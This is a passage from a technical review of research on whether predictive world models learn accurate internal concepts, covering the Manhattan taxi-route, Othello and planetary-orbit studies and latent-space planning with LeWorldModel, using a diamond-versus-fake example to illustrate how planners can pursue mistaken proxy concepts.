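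*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* is closer to the planner's situation. It examines what makes the redness of a marker and the redness of a car the same concept. It proves that if a latent is approximately natural over a mixture of several distributions, and stays so when the proportions change, then it is approximately natural over each distribution separately. A designer could use this to test whether a concept carries over from ordinary states to the ones the planner seeks. A concept that is natural only in ordinary states would fail the test, but "sparkle" would pass if photographs were the only observations.

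## What trained models' concepts do outside their training data

The theorems on identifiability mostly describe models that predict perfectly. Real networks come close to perfect prediction only on data like their training data, so researchers have to test what the networks' internal variables track. In several experiments that scored a model's predictions and concepts separately, the predictions were often much better than the concepts.

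### Taxi routes without a street map

In an early test of this kind, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked whether transformers, the type of network behind current language models, could learn the layout of Manhattan from directions alone. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated three sets of routes on a map of 4,580 intersections: shortest routes, shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and random walks. The networks received only a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, and learned to predict the next direction.

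The networks did very well on the usual checks. Nearly every turn they ranked first was legal at the taxi's current intersection. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read a quantity from a network's internal state, identified that intersection more than 90% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of the start and destination pairs that were not in the training data.

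Vafa and colleagues then added two harder tests. The first uses pairs of routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both routes, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same ones after each. The second test adds detours. At each turn, the researchers had a fixed probability of replacing the network's choice with a random legal turn. They then checked whether the taxi still reached its destination along real streets.

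| Training routes | Probe finds intersection | Same-place test | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered street lengths | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

When detours occurred at 1% of turns, the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99% success to 69%. Its training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so roughly one route in three would meet at least one detour. That is close to the 30-point drop in success, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route fail.

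Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. Some streets labelled north-west ran east, and others would have needed flyovers. When they corrupted correct routes at the network's own error rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional errors don't explain the distortions.

Vafa and colleagues use a modified game of Connect 4 to explain how a network can predict well without a coherent map. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. They prove that a model must have recovered all the rules if its next steps are right after every possible sequence. But a model that gets nearly every next step right may have recovered almost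 none of them.

Prediction error can correct mistakes like the detour failures, because the networks proposed turns that didn't exist. The random-walk results support this, since random walks include many turns that a sensible driver wouldn't take. However, the network trained on random walks was also larger than the one trained on shortest routes and was trained on about 40 times as much data, so variety may not explain the whole difference. The concept of "current intersection" was not a planning target in this study, and the networks did not learn from the detours.

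Networks trained to play the board game Othello showed a similar contrast. When researchers forced the networks off their chosen moves, one trained on championship games failed immediately, while one trained on synthetic games kept playing almost perfectly.

Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one seating. But when two different sets of clues allowed the same seatings, it accepted the same further clues in only about 21% of cases. Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The puzzles tested only the models' answers, so the results don't show whether a probe for a concept inside a language model would stay accurate in unfamiliar situations.

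### Orbits without gravity

In a second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for a concept that a model could lack and still predict almost perfectly. They trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation.

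Kepler could also predict orbits very accurately, because he had found that planets move in ellipses. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the masses of the two bodies and the distance between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

To find out whether the network had learned anything like this force, the researchers fine-tuned it to report the force on each planet. For our solar system, they supplied the correct force at 1% of the points. They also scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which meant the right answer depended only on the sun's distance and direction, not on the planet's mass. The network's answers were poor, but a very simple method that looked up the two most similar labelled points did well when given the true state of the system.

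The researchers then fine-tuned the network on forces from thousands of systems and used software to search for a formula that matched its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that had the true state.

In the second test, no model could work out the force on a planet from its orbit alone, because the force depends on the planet's mass, which barely affects its orbit around a much heavier sun. Vafa and colleagues therefore included two labelled forces from every test system, from which a model could infer the missing constant. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the formula was wrong again.

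Their results for Othello come closer to the "sparkle" readout. They fine-tuned networks trained on moves to report the position of every piece on the board. The reported board was often wrong, but it often had exactly the same legal moves as the true board. The networks also treated different boards as more alike if the same moves were legal on both. They had learned the distinctions they needed to predict the next move, and were less reliable on other distinctions.

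A transformer can look back over the whole list of moves at every turn, so it doesn't have to carry the full board forward. It may therefore confuse two boards that have the same legal moves now without making worse predictions later, even if the boards' future legal moves differ. Recurrent networks, which update a running summary, did better than the transformer in a simpler world where an agent moves along a line of five positions. On a test of whether a network gives the same answers for sequences that end at the same position, one recurrent design scored 0.78 and the transformer 0.48 (1 is perfect).

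Fine-tuning on a small set of labels shows what a network tends to learn from those labels, but it doesn't show that the network lacks the information. The test is still relevant to a planner's target, because a designer who fits a "diamond" readout to a few labelled stones depends on the same tendency. In these experiments, researchers only read the concepts out. No planner pursued them, and the additional training used labels for the concept, not new observations.

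### Two ways to predict an orbit

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the orbit result to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own randomly initialised code, so neighbouring bins started out as unrelated as distant ones. After training, a linear probe could recover a bin's true coordinate from its code only roughly, with an R² of 0.86. A network that represents positions this badly will have trouble computing distances, on which the force depends.

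They then trained networks on the coordinates themselves, adding noise to the inputs so that small errors wouldn't build up. The networks predicted better, but whether they represented force depended on how many past positions they could see:

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

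Two recent positions are enough to calculate the next one from Newton's laws if the time step is short. A network given a hundred positions can fit an ellipse and continue along it. The networks given more positions also predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A designer who wanted the Newtonian concept would therefore have had to accept worse predictions.

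This answers the claim that such networks can't represent force, but it supports the view that prediction error alone doesn't determine which concept a network learns. Liu and colleagues got the network to learn force by restricting its input, and they already knew that force was the right concept. Their task was also easier than the original. Every simulated planet orbited the same sun, so acceleration depended only on position and the network didn't have to infer any masses. They tested for force with linear probes on simulated orbits. They expect the Newtonian network to predict better in situations unlike its training data, but they didn't test this.

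Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that a transformer has no pressure to keep a compact summary because it can look back at everything it has seen. They compare the result to Ptolemy's model of the heavens, which accurately predicted the view from Earth, including the Moon's position in the sky, but was badly wrong about the Moon's distance. It implied that the Moon was twice as close at some times as at others.

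To fix this, they train the transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next observation. They prove that if both predictions are as good as possible, each internal state must contain all the information from the past that helps predict the future. This would stop a network from confusing two Othello boards that allow the same next move but different later ones. It wouldn't help a network tell the diamond from the glass copy, because their observations never differ.

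The taxi routes have become a benchmark for methods like this. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) uses them to test networks trained to predict several steps at once, because next-step prediction tends to hide impossible routes.

### Physical quantities in LeWorldModel

Some models trained only to predict do contain accurate physical concepts. The joint-embedding model LeWorldModel is a good example. Maes and colleagues trained probes to read physical quantities from its embeddings of PushT, the task with a T-shaped block. For each quantity, they measured the correlation between the probe's answer and the true value:

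| Quantity | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the agent | 0.974 | 0.998 |
| Position of the block | 0.986 | 0.999 |
| Angle of the block | 0.902 | 0.990 |

The training loss did not include positions or angles. The gap between the two columns shows that the angle is mostly present but not encoded linearly, so a linear readout would recover it less accurately. A separate network could also reconstruct the camera image from an embedding of just 192 numbers. In a task with a robot arm and a cube, reconstructions of predicted futures kept the general layout but lost some detail, such as the exact angle of the gripper.

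Maes and colleagues also tested whether prediction error rises when something impossible happens. They altered recordings from three simulated worlds so that an object suddenly jumped to a random place or changed colour. The error rose sharply when an object jumped, and the increase was statistically significant in all three worlds. The increase after a colour change was smaller and not significant.

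The first result is good evidence for the defenders of prediction error. The model had learned that objects move continuously, and a violation produced a large error that further training could use. Whether the second result is good depends on what the designer cares about. Ignoring colour is a strength in these tasks because only position matters. But if someone swaps a diamond for a fake in the same spot, the stone's appearance changes while its position stays the same, and an encoder that gives little weight to appearance might respond only weakly to the swap.

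Maes and colleagues read these quantities out with probes but don't use the readouts for planning. LeWorldModel plans toward the embedding of a goal image, and its weights stay fixed while it plans. We therefore can't tell from high probe scores whether distance to the goal embedding is a good measure of progress.

### Whether distance to a goal ranks plans correctly

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, tested whether LeWorldModel's scores for plans match the plans' real outcomes. For each of 30 pairs of starts and goals, taken from PushT recordings that the model hadn't trained on, they sampled 64 random plans. The model scored each plan by the distance between the plan's predicted outcome and the goal embedding. The researchers then ran the same plans in a simulator and measured how far from the goal each one ended. The average rank correlation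 between the model's scores and the real outcomes was 0.28.

They then trained variants of the model with extra tasks. One variant also had to work out which action connected two successive embeddings. Another had to do that and predict the action a demonstrator took on the way to a goal. The planner didn't use these extra outputs, so they could help only by changing the embeddings. Wang and colleagues measured the correlation again on 15 pairs, first for random plans, then halfway through the planner's search, and finally among the 30 best plans at the end:

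| Model | Random plans | Halfway | Best plans | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 49% |
| With action prediction | 0.52 | 0.26 | −0.09 | 64% |
| With both extra tasks | 0.54 | 0.25 | −0.01 | 93% |

The planner's success rate varied by 43 percentage points across these models, although probes for the state and the actions gave almost the same results for all of them, with R² values that differed by at most 0.03. The models contained much the same information but arranged it differently.

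The following bounds show why good predictions don't guarantee a good ranking. Let D be the real distance from the goal at the end of a plan, and let ε be the largest error in the predicted final embedding. Let μ and L be the smallest and largest factors by which the encoder scales real distances. Then

μD − ε ≤ distance in the model ≤ LD + ε

Suppose μ = 1, L = 2 and ε = 0.5. A plan that ends 1 unit from the goal can have a model distance as high as 2.5, and a plan that ends 2 units away can have one as low as 1.5, so the planner may choose the worse plan. The bounds guarantee the correct order only if the second plan ends more than 3 units away. Perfect predictions would reduce ε to 0, but the second plan would still have to end more than 2 units away because the encoder would still distort distances. If a diamond and a glass copy had the same embedding, μ would be 0 and the bounds wouldn't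 guarantee any ranking.

The correlations may fall because the search seeks out plans on which the score is wrong. They could also fall because the search discards the clearly bad plans, leaving plans so close in quality that small errors scramble their order. The result for the model with both extra tasks suggests that the second explanation matters a lot. Its score could not rank the best plans at all, yet the model succeeded 93% of the time, so most of those plans were probably adequate. If the search had been filling the final set with plans that scored well but were bad, success should have been much lower.

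The correlations don't fully explain the success rates either. The two variants ranked random plans about equally well, but one succeeded far more often. Their large advantage over LeWorldModel came after a single pass through the training data, but in a comparison with published results, the better variant reached 98.7% on PushT, against 96% for LeWorldModel.

Unlike the earlier studies, this one tested the planner's actual target. But the models learned only from recordings, not from the outcomes of their plans. Wang and colleagues trained each configuration once, on four short simulated tasks, so a different random start might change the figures. The target was the whole goal image, which is less specific than a concept such as "diamond".

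### A ball missing from the latent state

The PushT models contained the relevant information even when it was badly arranged. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (Zhu, Penachio and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where the information seems to have been missing. The simulated world contains a white ball that bounces around by itself and a red ball that moves only when the planner pushes it. The planner has to move the red ball to a target without hitting the white one.

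They trained a small version of LeWorldModel on this world and compared pairs of images. If the embeddings represent a ball's position, then the more that position differs between two images, the farther apart their embeddings should generally be. The rank correlation between the two distances was about 0.4 for the white ball and about 0 for the red ball. The loss term had spread out the embeddings as intended, but they seemed to vary with other features of the images and not with the position of the red ball, the only object the planner controlled.

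The training loss doesn't penalize this, because neither the predicted embedding nor the actual one contains the red ball. A loss on predicted pixels would have penalized the model for drawing the red ball in the wrong place. Zhu and colleagues call an encoder like this "lazy", because it keeps only enough of the scene to make its own embeddings predictable.

The planner's target was the embedding of an image with the red ball in the right place. This embedding was hardly different from that of the same scene with the ball elsewhere, so it gave the planner almost no guidance. The planner succeeded in 1.1% of attempts when the target was four steps away and never succeeded when it was eight steps away.

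To correct this, Zhu and colleagues trained a small additional network to recover the balls' positions and sizes from the embedding, which forced the encoder to represent them. Success rose to 92.4% at four steps and 62.1% at eight. The correlation for the red ball rose to 0.43, while the one for the white ball fell from 0.42 to 0.33, perhaps because the encoder had to fit both into the embedding. With six white balls, the original model's embeddings tracked none of the balls, and the extra training raised success at four steps from 1.9% to 67.2%.

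The correct positions came from the simulator. Outside a simulator, an object detector could find balls and boxes in video, but it couldn't label a diamond as real if a fake would look the same on camera.

The correlation is an imperfect guide to what an embedding contains. It was close to zero for the original model in two other tasks, yet planning succeeded in 85% of attempts with a two-jointed arm and 66% with a cube, so those embeddings must have contained useful information that the correlation didn't detect. For the red ball, the stronger evidence is that planning failed almost completely until the encoder had to represent the ball. That test was strict, because the planner had to get within one pixel of the target without replanning, but the repaired model usually managed this at four steps.

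As in the PushT study, the planner pursued a target in the latent space of a model that was no longer being trained. Continued training on the planner's own images might not have helped, because with the same loss the model would have left out the red ball in those images too.

### Learning from which plans worked

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the outcomes of executed plans in *D-JEPA*. They address a problem that Wang and colleagues measured in the last few plans left in a search, where a plan that the model places nearer the goal may turn out worse than an alternative. D-JEPA learns from executed plans how the competing futures should compare and builds those comparisons into its representation of the future, so the planner can still choose plans by their distance to the goal.

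This is closer to the loop that defenders of prediction error describe, because the results of carrying out plans change the quantity that the planner pursues. But the correction requires knowing which plan did better, which takes a measure of success in addition to the next observation. When the target is a robot's position, a simulator or a camera can provide that measure. For the stone in the box, a camera that detects only sparkle would register the glass copy as a success, and training on that comparison would strengthen the wrong concept.
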